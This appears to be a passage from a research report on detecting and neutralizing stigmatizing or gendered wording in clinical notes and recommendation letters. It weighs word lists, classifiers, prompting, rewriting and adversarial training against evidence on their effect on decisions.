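Lists of addiction terms are more accurate. Sethi and colleagues found 42,641 notes in an older version of MIMIC that contained a term such as "addict" or "drunk", and after review they labeled 90% of them stigmatizing. A conference abstract, *Identification and Analysis of Context-Specific Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Notes*, reports that only five of 21 commonly cited terms were almost always stigmatizing in a collection of 80 million notes. A hospital that searched for just those five would get few false alarms but would miss stigmatizing language that used other terms.

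Lists can also contradict each other. The study of AI drafts lists "declined" as a stigmatizing term, but *Identifying stigmatizing and positive/preferred language in obstetric clinical notes* (Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues, 2024) gives "the patient declined" as an example of preferred language, because it presents her as making a choice. A doctor who changes "refused" to "declined" improves the note by the obstetric study's standard but doesn't reduce the number of stigmatizing terms counted by the AI draft study.

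Like the faint praise in the cardiology letters, some slanted sentences in clinical notes contain no suspicious word. Scroggins and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports daily palpitations and chest pain "but able to walk several city blocks without issue". Their annotators thought this wording cast doubt on her credibility, but a word list that included "but" would flag almost every note.

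### Finding the words in the texts themselves

A fixed list finds only wording that somebody thought of in advance. Researchers can instead compare two sets of texts, such as letters about women and letters about men, and look for the words that distinguish them. Ranking words by the difference in their counts favors common words, while ranking them by the ratio favors rare ones. Weighted log-odds, which Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn introduced in *Fightin' Words* (2008) to compare political speeches, is a way around both problems. The score for word $w$ starts with

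$$\delta_w = \log\frac{y_w^A+\alpha_w}{n^A+\alpha_0-y_w^A-\alpha_w} \;-\; \log\frac{y_w^B+\alpha_w}{n^B+\alpha_0-y_w^B-\alpha_w}$$

Here $y_w^A$ is the number of times the word occurs in set A, and $n^A$ is the total number of words in that set. The prior, $\alpha_w$, adds some imaginary occurrences to both sets, more for words that are common in general, and $\alpha_0$ is the sum of these additions over all words. Without the prior, a word that never occurs in one set would get an infinite score. Each fraction is the odds of drawing the word at random from that set, so $\delta_w$ is positive when the word is more typical of set A. The second step divides by an estimate of the standard error:

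$$z_w = \frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_w^A+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{y_w^B+\alpha_w}}}$$

In this invented example, each set of letters has 100,000 words. The prior adds 10,000 to each set's word count, divided among the words in proportion to how often each appears in the two sets combined.

| Word | Letters about women | Letters about men | Difference | $\delta_w$ | $z_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
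| patient | 2,100 | 2,000 | 100 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| delightful | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0.98 | 2.9 |
| ceramics | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3.04 | 1.2 |

"Patient" has the largest difference in counts and "ceramics" has the largest $\delta_w$, but all three uses of "ceramics" could come from one letter. "Delightful" ranks first by $z$ score.

A score of 2.9 would be convincing if "delightful" were the only word tested, but a ranking of thousands of words needs a correction like the one Rickman used for the London care records. The formula also treats every occurrence as independent, so if a single professor calls every female student delightful, the word may rise to the top of the list. Counting writers instead of occurrences would guard against this. A high score also doesn't mean that a word is unfair. If more women than men apply after working with children, "pediatric" will score high.

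### Guessing gender from a letter without "he"

Words that reveal little on their own may reveal more together. A leakage test can detect this because its classifier uses all the words left after names and pronouns are removed.

In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 8,992 letters to an American anesthesiology residency program, 69% of them about men. They replaced names with placeholders and changed every male word on a long list to its female counterpart, so "he" became "she" and "fraternity" became "sorority". Neutral words such as "they" would have made many sentences ungrammatical. They then trained three models to guess the applicant's gender: DistilBERT and RoBERTa, two small models often used to classify text, and the larger Llama 2.

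DistilBERT guessed gender correctly 99.9% of the time when the letters kept their original pronouns. The abstract reports accuracy of up to 68% on the de-gendered letters, but this doesn't show strong leakage, because a program that always guessed "male" would be right 69% of the time. The paper's results for these letters show accuracy of only 61% to 63%. The only scores near 68% come from versions of Llama 2 trained after the researchers had masked more words, and those versions guessed "male" for nearly every letter.

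The better evidence is that DistilBERT guessed "female" for 40% of the letters about women and 26% of the letters about men. If the letters had revealed nothing about gender, the two percentages would be about equal. Its accuracy was 40% on women's letters and 74% on men's, an average of 57%, compared with 50% for random guessing. So the wording does reveal gender, but weakly. Of the letters the model labeled "female", 41% were about women, compared with 31% of all the letters.

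A leakage test can show that information is present but cannot prove that it is absent, because a better classifier might find more. These models were several years old and read at most 512 tokens of each letter.

### Which words gave it away

Alexander and colleagues used two methods to find words that distinguished women's letters from men's. One was TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which multiplies how often a word occurs in a document by a weight that is higher when fewer documents contain the word. They merged all the women's letters into one document and all the men's into another. With only two documents, every word that occurs in both gets the same weight, so the method essentially ranks words by difference in frequency and favors common ones. "Research", "leadership" and "compassionate" were more typical of women's letters, and "knowledge", "calm" and "humble"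 of men's.

The top "adjective" for women was "identifi", apparently a fragment of a placeholder for names. Either the writers used women's names more often than men's, or the anonymizing program treated women's names differently. Either way, a classifier could have learned a pattern from the placeholders that has nothing to do with praise.

SHAP measures how much each word changes a model's prediction. Suppose a model gives a letter a 31% chance of being about a woman when the words "delightful" and "bedside" are both hidden. The chance is 41% with only "delightful" shown, 33% with only "bedside", and 47% with both. "Delightful" adds 10 points without "bedside" and 14 with it, so its SHAP value is the average, 12. "Bedside" adds 2 points without "delightful" and 6 with it, for an average of 4. The two values add up to the full rise of 16 points. For a real letter, the method estimates this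 average over many combinations of words.

SHAP linked "humanitarian", "delightful", "wonderful" and "children" to women, and "respectful", "military", "combat" and "humble" to men. "Delightful" may be faint praise for a future anesthesiologist, but "military" and "combat" probably describe what some of the men did before medical school.

SHAP explains the model's guesses, not the letters themselves, and this model was often wrong. Alexander and colleagues also masked words one at a time in some of the letters and counted how often DistilBERT's guess changed. Masking "leadership" changed the guess from male to female about nine times and from female to male three times. They conclude that the word marks a letter as a man's, but their TF-IDF table shows it slightly more often in women's letters. A split at least as uneven as nine to three would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so these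 counts are weak evidence about any single word.

### Judging a word in its sentence

To find stigmatizing wording, as opposed to wording that reveals gender, a detector needs examples that people have labeled. Harrigian, Zirikly and colleagues (2023), in *Characterization of Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records*, first used a word list to find candidate passages and then trained a classifier to judge each one in context. Physicians and research assistants labeled about 5,200 passages from Johns Hopkins and 5,000 from MIMIC, each with up to ten words on either side of the listed term. The labels covered three kinds of judgment:

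- Credibility and obstinacy labels record whether the passage expresses disbelief, presents the patient as difficult, or does neither.
- Compliance labels record whether it gives a negative, neutral or positive account of how the patient follows medical advice.
- Descriptor labels record whether words about the patient's behavior and manner are negative, neutral or positive, or do not apply.

The table gives F1 scores on the Johns Hopkins passages, averaged over all the labels. F1 combines precision, the share of a detector's flags that are right, with recall, the share of relevant passages it finds. A perfect score is 1.

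| What the classifier used | Credibility | Compliance | Descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the listed term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Only the surrounding words | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Both, in a simple word-count model | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Both, in the language model BERT | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| BERT trained on the Boston notes instead | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The term alone was a fairly good guide for descriptors, presumably because a word like "belligerent" is rarely neutral. Judgments about credibility depended more on how the term and its context combined, and BERT helped most with those.

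Scores fell whenever the researchers tested a classifier on passages from the other hospital. Some of the Boston passages described a relative rather than the patient, because many patients in intensive care could not speak for themselves. Others came from psychiatric notes in which patients described their own behavior. A classifier trained at Johns Hopkins had few such cases in its training data and often misclassified them.

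### Fine-tuning or prompting

BERT needs fine-tuning, which means further training on thousands of labeled passages. A general model such as Llama can answer without this training when given an instruction, with or without a few examples. Three studies compared the two approaches. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen) used Harrigian's Boston passages with a simpler yes-or-no label. Landi and colleagues used their own passages, and Sethi and colleagues used 77,104 whole notes. The F1 scores are comparable only within a row.

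| Test | Llama, brief instruction | Llama, with guidance or examples | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston passages (Chen and colleagues) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| New York obstetric notes (Landi and colleagues) | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Boston notes, after tuning on the New York notes (Landi and colleagues) | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Intensive care notes (Sethi and colleagues) | about 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

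Fine-tuning scored higher in every comparison, but prompting can come close with much less data. In the first row, Llama 3 scored 0.90 with 32 labeled examples and a prompt that named the suspicious word and listed five ways language can stigmatize, while the fine-tuned model needed 3,543 examples to score 0.93. These scores are less impressive than they look because 64% of the passages were stigmatizing, so a program that flagged every passage would score 0.78. The five models that Chen and colleagues tested averaged only 0.75 with the briefest prompt.

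Landi and colleagues also found that naming the suspicious word helped most. It raised Llama's score on the New York notes from 0.34 to 0.78 before they added any examples.

The title of their paper recommends fine-tuning over prompting, but the evidence for that is much weaker when a detector is used at another hospital. The score of the best fine-tuned model, GatorTron, fell from 0.96 in New York to 0.66 in Boston, a drop of about 31% (the paper gives 44%). GatorTron's developers had also included MIMIC notes in its original training, which may have helped it in Boston. A small fine-tuned Llama scored 0.56 in Boston, below the large prompted Llama's 0.59. Landi and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the change of medical specialty. That is plausible, since "angry" was always stigmatizing in the obstetric passages but sometimes neutral in Boston. But the hospital and the specialty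 changed together, so the test cannot separate their effects.

Sethi and colleagues report that keyword search scored only 0.68, far below their language models, but their keyword search was unusually weak. They had built the test data by searching for listed terms and then removing harmless uses, so repeating that search would have scored about 0.95. Their baseline compared single words with the list, which probably made it miss phrases such as "alcohol abuse". A harder test, in which every note contained a listed term, better shows the value of context. On that test, the fine-tuned model scored 0.90 and the prompted one 0.69.

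Small changes to a prompt can greatly change how many notes a detector flags as stigmatizing. Xavier and colleagues tested two small Llama models on 3,643 notes, about half of them stigmatizing. Without examples in the prompt, the larger model caught 15% of the stigmatizing notes and correctly passed 98% of the others. With six examples, it caught 94% but correctly passed only 47% of the others, wrongly flagging neutral phrases such as "controlled diabetes". By comparison, changing the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, moved its accuracy by about one point.

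All of these models are small or a few years old, partly because MIMIC's rules kept Chen and colleagues from sending its notes to commercial models such as GPT-4. Current models may well need fewer examples and less guidance, but the studies do not test this.

### When most flags are wrong

Many of these tests used data in which about half of the texts were stigmatizing. Suppose that in a hospital's real notes only 5% of sentences are. A detector catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90% of the rest (its specificity). In 1,000 sentences, it flags 45 of the 50 stigmatizing ones and 95 of the 950 others. Only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are right. In general,

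$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of sentences that are stigmatizing. Catching every stigmatizing sentence would raise precision only to 34%. Raising specificity to 99% would bring it to 83%, so a detector for rare wording mainly needs to avoid false alarms.

Sethi and colleagues saw this effect in 288,130 notes from the University of Wisconsin, 0.72% of which they had labeled stigmatizing. Their fine-tuned model had an F1 score, averaged over stigmatizing and other notes, of 0.98 on a balanced sample but 0.76 on the full set. If the model still caught nearly all the stigmatizing notes in the full set, only a little over a third of its flags were right. With that many false alarms, doctors may soon ignore all the flags.

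A detector can also seem better at judging one kind of note than another because the share of stigmatizing notes differs. Xavier and colleagues report accuracy of 69% on emergency department notes and 56% on plans of care, and suggest that informal writing is easier to judge. But the models were about equally good at both. They caught 39% of the stigmatizing emergency notes and 35% of the stigmatizing plans of care, and correctly labeled 84% and 87% of the rest as not stigmatizing. Averaged over all settings, they answered "not stigmatizing" most of the time, which was right more often for emergency notes because a smaller share of those were stigmatizing.

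False alarms also make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose 6% of sentences about Black patients and 4% of sentences about white patients are stigmatizing. The detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity would flag 14.8% and 13.2%, so the rate for Black patients would look only 12% higher instead of 50% higher. A hospital could correct for this by having people check random samples of flagged and unflagged sentences to estimate the detector's error rates on its own notes.

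### Labels that people dispute

Each of these scores measures how well a detector agrees with human labels, but people often disagree about those labels. Scroggins and colleagues had pairs of annotators look for stigmatizing passages in obstetric notes. The annotators agreed 72% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.4. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures imply that the annotators would have agreed about 53% of the time by chance.

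Harrigian's annotators agreed far more closely on the Boston passages, with an average kappa above 0.9, but they had an easier task. They judged a listed term in a short passage, while Scroggins' annotators had to find the passages themselves. The high agreement may therefore reflect clear instructions rather than labels that capture everything a patient would mind. Clinicians and researchers produced all of these labels, and patients might judge the same sentences differently.

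Annotators usually discuss disagreements until they settle on one label, which hides how close the decision was. Scroggins and colleagues admit that some readers would see "drinks 6x/week" as an objective fact. A detector that labels the phrase objective is still scored as wrong. One remedy is to keep every annotator's label and train the detector to predict what share of readers would object. A hospital could then flag only sentences that most readers would object to.

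The final label can be wrong too. Sethi and colleagues had an addiction specialist review the notes that their models had flagged but the original labels had not. The specialist agreed with the fine-tuned model on 10 of 93 notes and with the prompted model on 22 of 186. Asking the models for reasons was less helpful, because the fine-tuned model reversed its answer on 45 of the 93 notes, which made its later explanation a poor guide to why it had flagged them.

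Wording that questions a patient's honesty was especially hard to detect. Scroggins and colleagues found only 51 examples in 1,771 notes. A search for similar sentences added 19 more, but the best model's F1 score was still 0.62, compared with 0.90 for language about marginalized identities, which often contains explicit words such as "obese". This matters because Huang and colleagues found that phrases expressing doubt led models to choose less treatment, and had a larger effect than blame or insults.

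### Detectors that err more for some patients

A detector can also add its own bias. If it catches fewer stigmatizing sentences about one group, that group's records appear less stigmatizing than they are. Chen and colleagues compared how often their detectors caught stigmatizing sentences about patients of different sexes, ages and races. Among the fine-tuned models, the largest gaps were 5 percentage points by sex, 11 by age and 6 by race. Among the prompted models, no gap was larger than 1.5 points.

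They conclude that prompting is fairer, but their racial comparison uses very few sentences. The dataset has only 69 stigmatizing sentences about Asian patients, so one more error would change that group's rate by more than a percentage point. With so few sentences, chance should usually produce gaps larger than 1.5 points, so the prompted models' nearly equal rates across racial groups are surprising and need to be repeated on more data.

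A plain word list can also misstate racial differences. Every sentence in the same dataset contains a listed term, but the annotators judged 72% of the sentences about Black patients stigmatizing in context, compared with 64% of those about white patients. A word list would count all these sentences equally and understate the difference. In other cases, word counts can exaggerate a racial gap by including harmless uses of "control".

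### Revealing, demeaning or harmful

People looking for "biased words" may mean words that reveal a person's group, words that demean the person, or words that change a decision. A word can do any of these without the others.

| Wording | Does it reveal the group? | Does it demean the person? | Does it change a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Humanitarian" in a letter | Slightly | No | Unknown |
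| "Sickle cell disease" in a note | Strongly | No | Yes, and it should |
| "Insists his pain is still a 10" | Hardly | Yes | Probably |
| "Blood pressure control" | Hardly | No | Only as a medical fact |

Harrigian and colleagues tested whether stigmatizing language reveals a patient's sex or race. They tried to predict both from BERT's internal representation of each flagged term in its context. After they neutralized gendered words, these predictions were, in all but one case, no better than predictions from the term itself, the medical specialty and the label. Doctors seem to use stigmatizing phrases in much the same way for everyone, though they may use them more often for some groups. The test used only short passages, and a whole note might reveal much more.

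A leakage test would therefore be a poor way to find insults in clinical notes, and a stigma detector would be a poor way to hide an applicant's gender. Neither method shows whether a word does harm. Alexander and colleagues tested whether masking a word changed their model's guess about an applicant's gender, but they had no data on which applicants the residency program selected.

Researchers need a wording-swap test, which deletes or replaces a term, to find out whether the term changes a decision. Deletion works when the term adds only the writer's attitude. For example, changing "Insists his pain is still a 10" to "His pain is still a 10" keeps the pain score. But deleting "noncompliant" from "noncompliant with insulin" leaves "with insulin", which suggests that the patient takes it. If the record supports it, "missed several insulin doses" is a better comparison because it keeps the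 fact.

The test also needs a trivial edit as a control, like the paraphrases in *Compared to What?*. Suppose a model scores how strongly to treat the man with sickle cell disease, and the score averages 62 over repeated runs when the note uses "insists". Replacing "insists" with "reports" raises the average to 70, while changing "after morphine" to "following morphine" lowers it to 61. The 8-point rise is much larger than the 1-point change from the trivial edit. The result from one note could still be due to chance, so the researcher would repeat the comparison on many notes that contain the same term.

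Testing terms only one at a time can miss their effect. If a note contains both "insists" and "drug-seeking", replacing only "insists" may not change the score, because "drug-seeking" already conveys the suspicion. The researcher should also replace all the suspect terms together, then put them back one at a time. SHAP automates a similar comparison by masking words, though this leaves unnatural gaps in the text. It would work on a treatment score as well as on a prediction of gender. Ranking terms by their effect on the score would show a hospital which ones are most worth rewriting.

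## Attempts to neutralize the wording

An organization can try to prevent slanted wording before anyone writes the assessment, or remove it before or while a model summarizes the assessment. Researchers have tested remedies at each stage, but most counted words or checked whether a program could still guess a person's group. Few checked whether the remedy changed the decision about that person.

### Standardized letters

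Emergency medicine introduced a standardized letter for residency applicants in 1996. On the current form, the Standardized Letter of Evaluation, the writer ranks a student against peers and adds a narrative. A word limit and instructions about what to cover leave less room for remarks about the student's charm or family.

*The Standardized Letter of Evaluation Narrative* (Miller, McCarthy and colleagues, 2019) compared the narratives for 822 men and women who applied to one program. It found differences in only two of 16 word categories. Women's letters had slightly more social words (23 against 21 per letter) and more words about ability (2 against 1). Chance alone would produce about one such difference in 16 tests, and the extra words about ability hardly disparage women.

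*Language Differences by Race in the Narrative Section* (Fletcher, Carter and colleagues, 2025) searched 2,288 letters for applicants to the University of Chicago's program for words from six short lists. At least one of the four compassion words ("caring", "kind", "empathy" and "compassionate") appeared in 24.9% of letters for Black applicants, 22.4% for Hispanic applicants and 16.9% for white applicants. After the researchers controlled for sex, exam score, honors and type of medical school, the odds of a letter containing a compassion word were still 1.61 times as high for Black applicants as for white ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.36), but the difference for Hispanic applicants was no longer significant. Words for agency, ability, achievement, hard work and outstanding quality showed no racial difference.

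The adjusted result would not be significant after correction for testing six lists, since its p-value is about 0.014 and the threshold would be 0.008. But an earlier study of the same form also found more communal language about Black applicants, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Fletcher and colleagues worry that praise for compassion can displace praise for competence. Their counts show little sign of this, although a letter that mentions skill once and kindness five times would count once on each list.

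It is unclear how much the standardized form itself reduces bias. Specialties differ in more than their letters, and Rana and colleagues found no broad differences in neurology's free-form letters either. They also cite a study of neurosurgery's standardized letters in which women more often received "letters of minimal assurance". The closest to a direct comparison is a 2017 study of ear, nose and throat applicants, which Miller and colleagues describe. Writers mentioned women's appearance less often in standardized letters than in narrative ones, but in both they called women "team players" more often than men. Most emergency departments now write standardized letters jointly, which may also help because one colleague can strike out another's odd remark. Miller and colleagues propose comparing a standardized and a full-length letter for the same candidate, which would separate the effect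 of the form from that of the specialty.

A form also replaces some of the written judgment with rankings, which can still be biased. Fletcher and colleagues cite a study that found racial differences in the rankings after controlling for other measures of performance. *Examining Gender Differences and the Impact of Additional Fourth Year Rotations* cites a 2020 study in which women ranked higher than men. Loaded words also persist alongside the rankings. In *The Standardized Letter of Evaluation*, a study of one program's applicants in 2016, students whose letters called them "quiet" were less likely to be ranked at the top, though the researchers did not establish why. A model that scores these forms would receive the ranking as a number, so neutralizing the narrative would not remove any bias in the ranking.

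### Rewriting the source text

Letters and notes that already exist need a different remedy. Alexander and colleagues tried to hide applicants' gender in the anesthesiology letters. They changed every "he" to "she", masked up to 60 other words that their two methods had linked to women or men, and retrained their classifiers on the remaining text.

The masking did little to stop the models from guessing gender. When accuracy is averaged over women's and men's letters, so that random guessing scores 50%, DistilBERT fell from 57.3% to 56% and RoBERTa rose from 55% to 57%. The test set had only about 900 letters, so both changes could easily be due to chance. The paper reports a much larger drop for Llama 2, but that drop comes from the versions that guessed "male" for nearly every letter. The gender signal is faint and spread over hundreds of words, so masking 60 of them probably doesn't remove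 it.

The masked words included "research" and "leadership", which a residency program has good reason to consider. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that removing such cues would also hide candidates' strengths and leave broken sentences that might be hard for people to read. They suggest a program could instead use the software to warn reviewers about gendered language in a letter. They did not test whether a model scores masked letters more fairly.

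Huang and colleagues had a model rewrite whole clinical notes. In the prompt, they defined doubt, blame and maligning, and told the model to paraphrase neutrally, keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. The same model then chose a treatment based on its own rewrite. For each illness, the researchers tested only the model whose treatment choices had shifted most, such as DeepSeek for sickle cell disease and Qwen for obesity.

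Treatment choices remained skewed, and attitude scores barely improved. Huang and colleagues conclude that models have trouble recognizing stigmatizing language even though it influences them. They may be right, but their notes suggest another possible explanation. In the neutral sickle cell note, the man missed an appointment and a refill because he had moved and now had to wheel himself three blocks from the bus stop. The stigmatizing note mentions the bus stop but does not connect it with the appointment or the medicine. He simply "no-showed" and was "poorly compliant". A rewriter that isn't allowed to add information can change "no-showed" to "missed his appointment" but cannot supply the reason, so even a perfect rewrite would leave him looking less reliable than in the neutral note.

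Rewriting can also add errors. Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026), in *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite English translations of 63 German psychiatric notes as empathetic versions for patients. In a random sample of 20, psychiatrists counted 134 errors, or 6.7 per note. Speculation was the most common type, with 55 errors, and appeared in 19 of the 20 notes. The psychiatrists found no omissions, which the researchers attribute partly to a prompt that stressed keeping everything.

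A few of the changes show how a kinder tone can alter the content:

| Psychiatrist's note | Rewritten note | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "forgot appointment, apologizes" | The patient "expressed regret" and apologized "for the oversight" | The model added a feeling |
| "No suicidality" | The patient "does not express any suicidal thoughts" | A judgment about thoughts, intentions and behavior now covers only thoughts |
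| A prescription marked "n3", a package size | "three times a day" | The model invented a dosage |

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones should make fewer mistakes of the third kind. The psychiatrists' agreement on what counted as an error was also below the usual standard. The first kind of change may be harder to eliminate, because asking a model for empathy encourages it to write about feelings the note does not record.

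*Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care* is the protocol for ENGAGE, a system that would automatically find and replace stigmatizing language in home care notes. The researchers plan to interview patients as well as nurses about which terms to avoid, but there are no results yet.

### Instructions to the summarizer

A prompt is the easiest remedy, and it is very effective when judged by word counts. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language* describes a test of 14 models on 60 questions about alcohol and drug use. Physicians found stigmatizing language in 35.4% of the answers without a special prompt and 6.3% with one. The hospital describes this as an 88% lower likelihood, but 88% is the fall in the odds, while the share of answers with such language fell by 82%.

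The models in this test answered questions rather than summarizing patient records. The result therefore concerns words that models introduce, such as "addict" instead of "person with substance use disorder", and does not show whether a model would drop "addict" if a doctor had already written it. Longer answers also contained stigmatizing language more often, so if the prompt made answers shorter, some of the improvement came from length. Mass General Brigham advises clinicians to proofread what models write, but Zhou and colleagues found that the share of note sections with a listed term rose after clinicians at Irvine edited the drafts.

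Huijzer and Chen told models to build the summary only from sentences or phrases in the original request. They did not report the effect of this prompt, because their summaries showed almost no demographic bias to reduce. In principle, extracting instead of paraphrasing should stop a model from changing "has" to "claims". But the model would still decide which sentences to keep, and any "claims" that a doctor wrote in those sentences would remain.

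Huijzer and Chen reported results for prompts that accompanied decisions. The best one combined rules about equal treatment, an instruction to act as an unbiased expert and a step-by-step procedure. On average it cut the gap between the most and least favored groups by about 27%, enough to reduce a gap of 10 percentage points to about 7. They measured these gaps by changing only the applicant's age, gender or background, so the result may not apply to slanted wording.

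In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, longer reasoning worked better than rewriting. When they set a model's reasoning effort to high or maximum, stigmatizing language lowered treatment scores less. But the scores still fell as the number of stigmatizing phrases grew, and for the cirrhosis patient, longer reasoning barely helped with the most hostile notes. Attitude scores again barely changed.

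### Training a model to ignore small changes

The developers of a summarizer can also change the model itself. Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, used adversarial training, which makes a model practice on inputs altered to mislead it. Their models have an encoder, which turns an article into a long list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into a summary. During training, a program alters the numbers:

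$$e' = e + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sgn}\!\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e}\right)$$

$e$ is the encoder's output and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a human-written reference summary. The derivative shows whether raising each number in $e$ would increase or decrease the loss, and $\operatorname{sgn}$ keeps only that direction, as plus or minus one. The program moves every number by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. The model then has to learn to produce the reference summary anyway. If the training works, a small change in the input, such as a different name, should no longer change the output much.

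In one test, researchers replaced the names in biographies with names associated with other countries, then counted the summaries that gave the person a different nationality from the one in the text. BART made this error in 5.61% of cases with ordinary training and 1.76% with adversarial training. Flan-T5's rate fell only from 0.76% to 0.72%. Switching from BART to Flan-T5 would therefore have reduced the error rate more than retraining BART did.

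The second test measured emotive language in summaries of political news. The table gives Flan-T5's results at different strengths of $\epsilon$. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with the reference, and a higher score is better.

| Strength | Emotive language | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.26 | 44.8 |
| 0.001 | 2.75 | 44.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 41.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 14.5 |

The summaries with the least emotive language were also nearly useless. Gupta and colleagues chose a setting of 0.01, where the loss of quality was moderate. However, the emotive score is a sum over words, so a shorter summary scores lower even if its tone is the same. Adversarial training also did not stop the model from inventing details. One summary of a church shooting included three wounded people whom the article did not mention.

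Nobody has tried AdvSumm on letters, reviews or clinical notes. It might help a model treat "insists" and "reports" alike, but it might also teach the model to overlook small changes that matter, such as the addition of "possible". If the reference summaries are slanted, a model trained to reproduce them would learn the slant. The method would also need modification to work with most of today's chatbots, because they have no separate encoder.

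### Fewer bad words, the same decision

The results on prompts and rewriting seem to conflict. According to Yesil Science, Yang, Gu and colleagues used prompts to cut the stigma rates of models working on real clinical data by up to 91.91%, with no loss of accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that treatment choices stayed skewed even after a model rewrote the note to remove the stigma.

Both results can be true, because the first is based on the words a model writes and the second on the decisions it makes. A model told to avoid stigmatizing terms still reads the original note. It can treat "insists" as a reason to doubt the patient, choose the weaker painkiller and explain the choice in polite language. The two measures may even move in opposite directions when models reason for longer. Longer reasoning made treatment choices less skewed in one study, but reasoning models had a higher stigma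 rate than other models in the other study, which used different models and tasks.

Unchanged accuracy does not show whether a prompt removed the effect of stigmatizing language. Suppose 5% of a hospital's notes contain such language, and it causes a wrong decision in one in five of them. Removing the whole effect would raise overall accuracy by only one percentage point, which would be hard to distinguish from the result of a prompt that removed the words but none of the effect. The 91.91% figure is also the best result, not the average.

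One experiment could reconcile the studies by measuring words and decisions on the same notes. A deciding model would read four versions of each note without knowing which was which. The scores here are invented:

| What the deciding model reads | Stigmatizing terms | Treatment score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral note | 0 | 80 |
| Stigmatizing note | 7 | 60 |
| A model's rewrite of the stigmatizing note | 1 | 66 |
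| Clinicians' rewrite of it, with nothing added | 0 | 72 |

In this example, the model's rewrite removes six of the seven terms (86%) but recovers only 6 of the 20 lost points. The clinicians' rewrite recovers another 6, which the model missed because it left a term in place or kept a hostile tone that no word list covers. The last 8 points depend on facts that appear only in the neutral note, such as why the man missed his refill. If the clinicians' rewrite scored 80 instead, the model's editing would account for all the points it failed to recover.

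Another test should give the deciding model the stigmatizing note itself, with an instruction to avoid stigmatizing terms in its answer. If the terms disappeared but the score stayed at 60, the instruction would have changed the wording without changing the judgment.

### What a neutral sentence can lose

In the cirrhosis case that Huang and colleagues wrote, the patient has badly swollen legs and takes diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. The stigmatizing note describes him as "intermittently noncompliant" with them "because of 'trouble' getting to the pharmacy". A summarizer could handle this in three ways:

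| Version | Summary | What the next doctor may do |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | "Intermittently noncompliant with diuretics because of 'trouble' getting to the pharmacy." | Lecture him about taking his medicine |
| Neutral, facts kept | "Has missed some diuretic doses because of trouble getting to the pharmacy." | Arrange a delivery |
| Neutral, facts lost | "Takes diuretics for leg swelling." | Conclude that the drugs are failing and raise the dose |

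The last version is the most dangerous, because a higher dose could harm his kidneys if he then took every pill. But a count of stigmatizing terms gives both neutral versions the same perfect score. Anyone who tests a prompt by counting terms should also check whether the rewording keeps facts like the missed doses.

Even the middle version involves a choice. The doctor's quotation marks around "trouble" suggest disbelief, and removing them presents the patient's explanation as true. The summarizer could write "he reports trouble getting to the pharmacy", but some lists would count "reports" as an expression of doubt. No wording is neutral about whether to believe him. A good default is to believe him about the pharmacy, since he knows how he gets there and the doctor probably doesn't.

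Letters pose the same problem, with less evidence for resolving it. Changing the cardiology letter's "frequently completes most required tasks" to "completes required tasks" would protect the man if the writer was prejudiced, but it would mislead the fellowship program if the man did leave work unfinished.

Neutral wording can also make a biased writer look trustworthy. In the obesity case, the stigmatizing note describes the patient's "dramatic wincing" when he put weight on the leg and his "poor effort" when the doctor tested how far the knee could move. A careful reader might notice the contempt and decide to examine the knee again. A summary that reports only that the test was incomplete because of limited effort removes the contempt but keeps the doctor's unfair interpretation, which now reads like a reliable examiner's finding. The patient would also have a harder time complaining about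 the note if he saw only the summary.

### Keeping the source in view

A summarizer doesn't have to choose between repeating a judgment and deleting it. It can also show where the judgment came from.

Attributing a judgment means naming the person who made it, such as the trainee who suspected a patient of drug-seeking. This could backfire when the writer is eminent, because a famous professor's faint praise may do more damage with the name attached. A summary that quotes a doctor quoting a patient should also make clear whose words they are.

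Counts show how widely people share an opinion. REFER tested prompts that make models count opinions in product reviews and political tweets, with mixed results. In a medical chart, the model would have to count observers instead of notes and write, for example, "one doctor suspected drug-seeking, and two later notes repeat it".

Links let a reader open the note behind each statement in a summary. They preserve the evidence of a writer's bias and make it easy to check whether the summary dropped a "possibly". But a doctor with a dozen patients may not open them, and people correct AI suggestions less often when doing so takes extra work. A reader who does follow the link will also see "insists" in the original, which may sway them just as it would have without the summary. Links don't help when software turns the note straight into a score and acts on it.

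No published experiment appears to have tested whether attribution or links make decisions about people fairer, and the tests of counts did not involve assessments of people. Until someone runs such an experiment, the safest format for a clinical summary is probably a neutral sentence that keeps the facts, with a link to the original wording. The next doctor would read that the man missed some doses and why, and a patient or an auditor could follow the link to see how the first doctor had put it.
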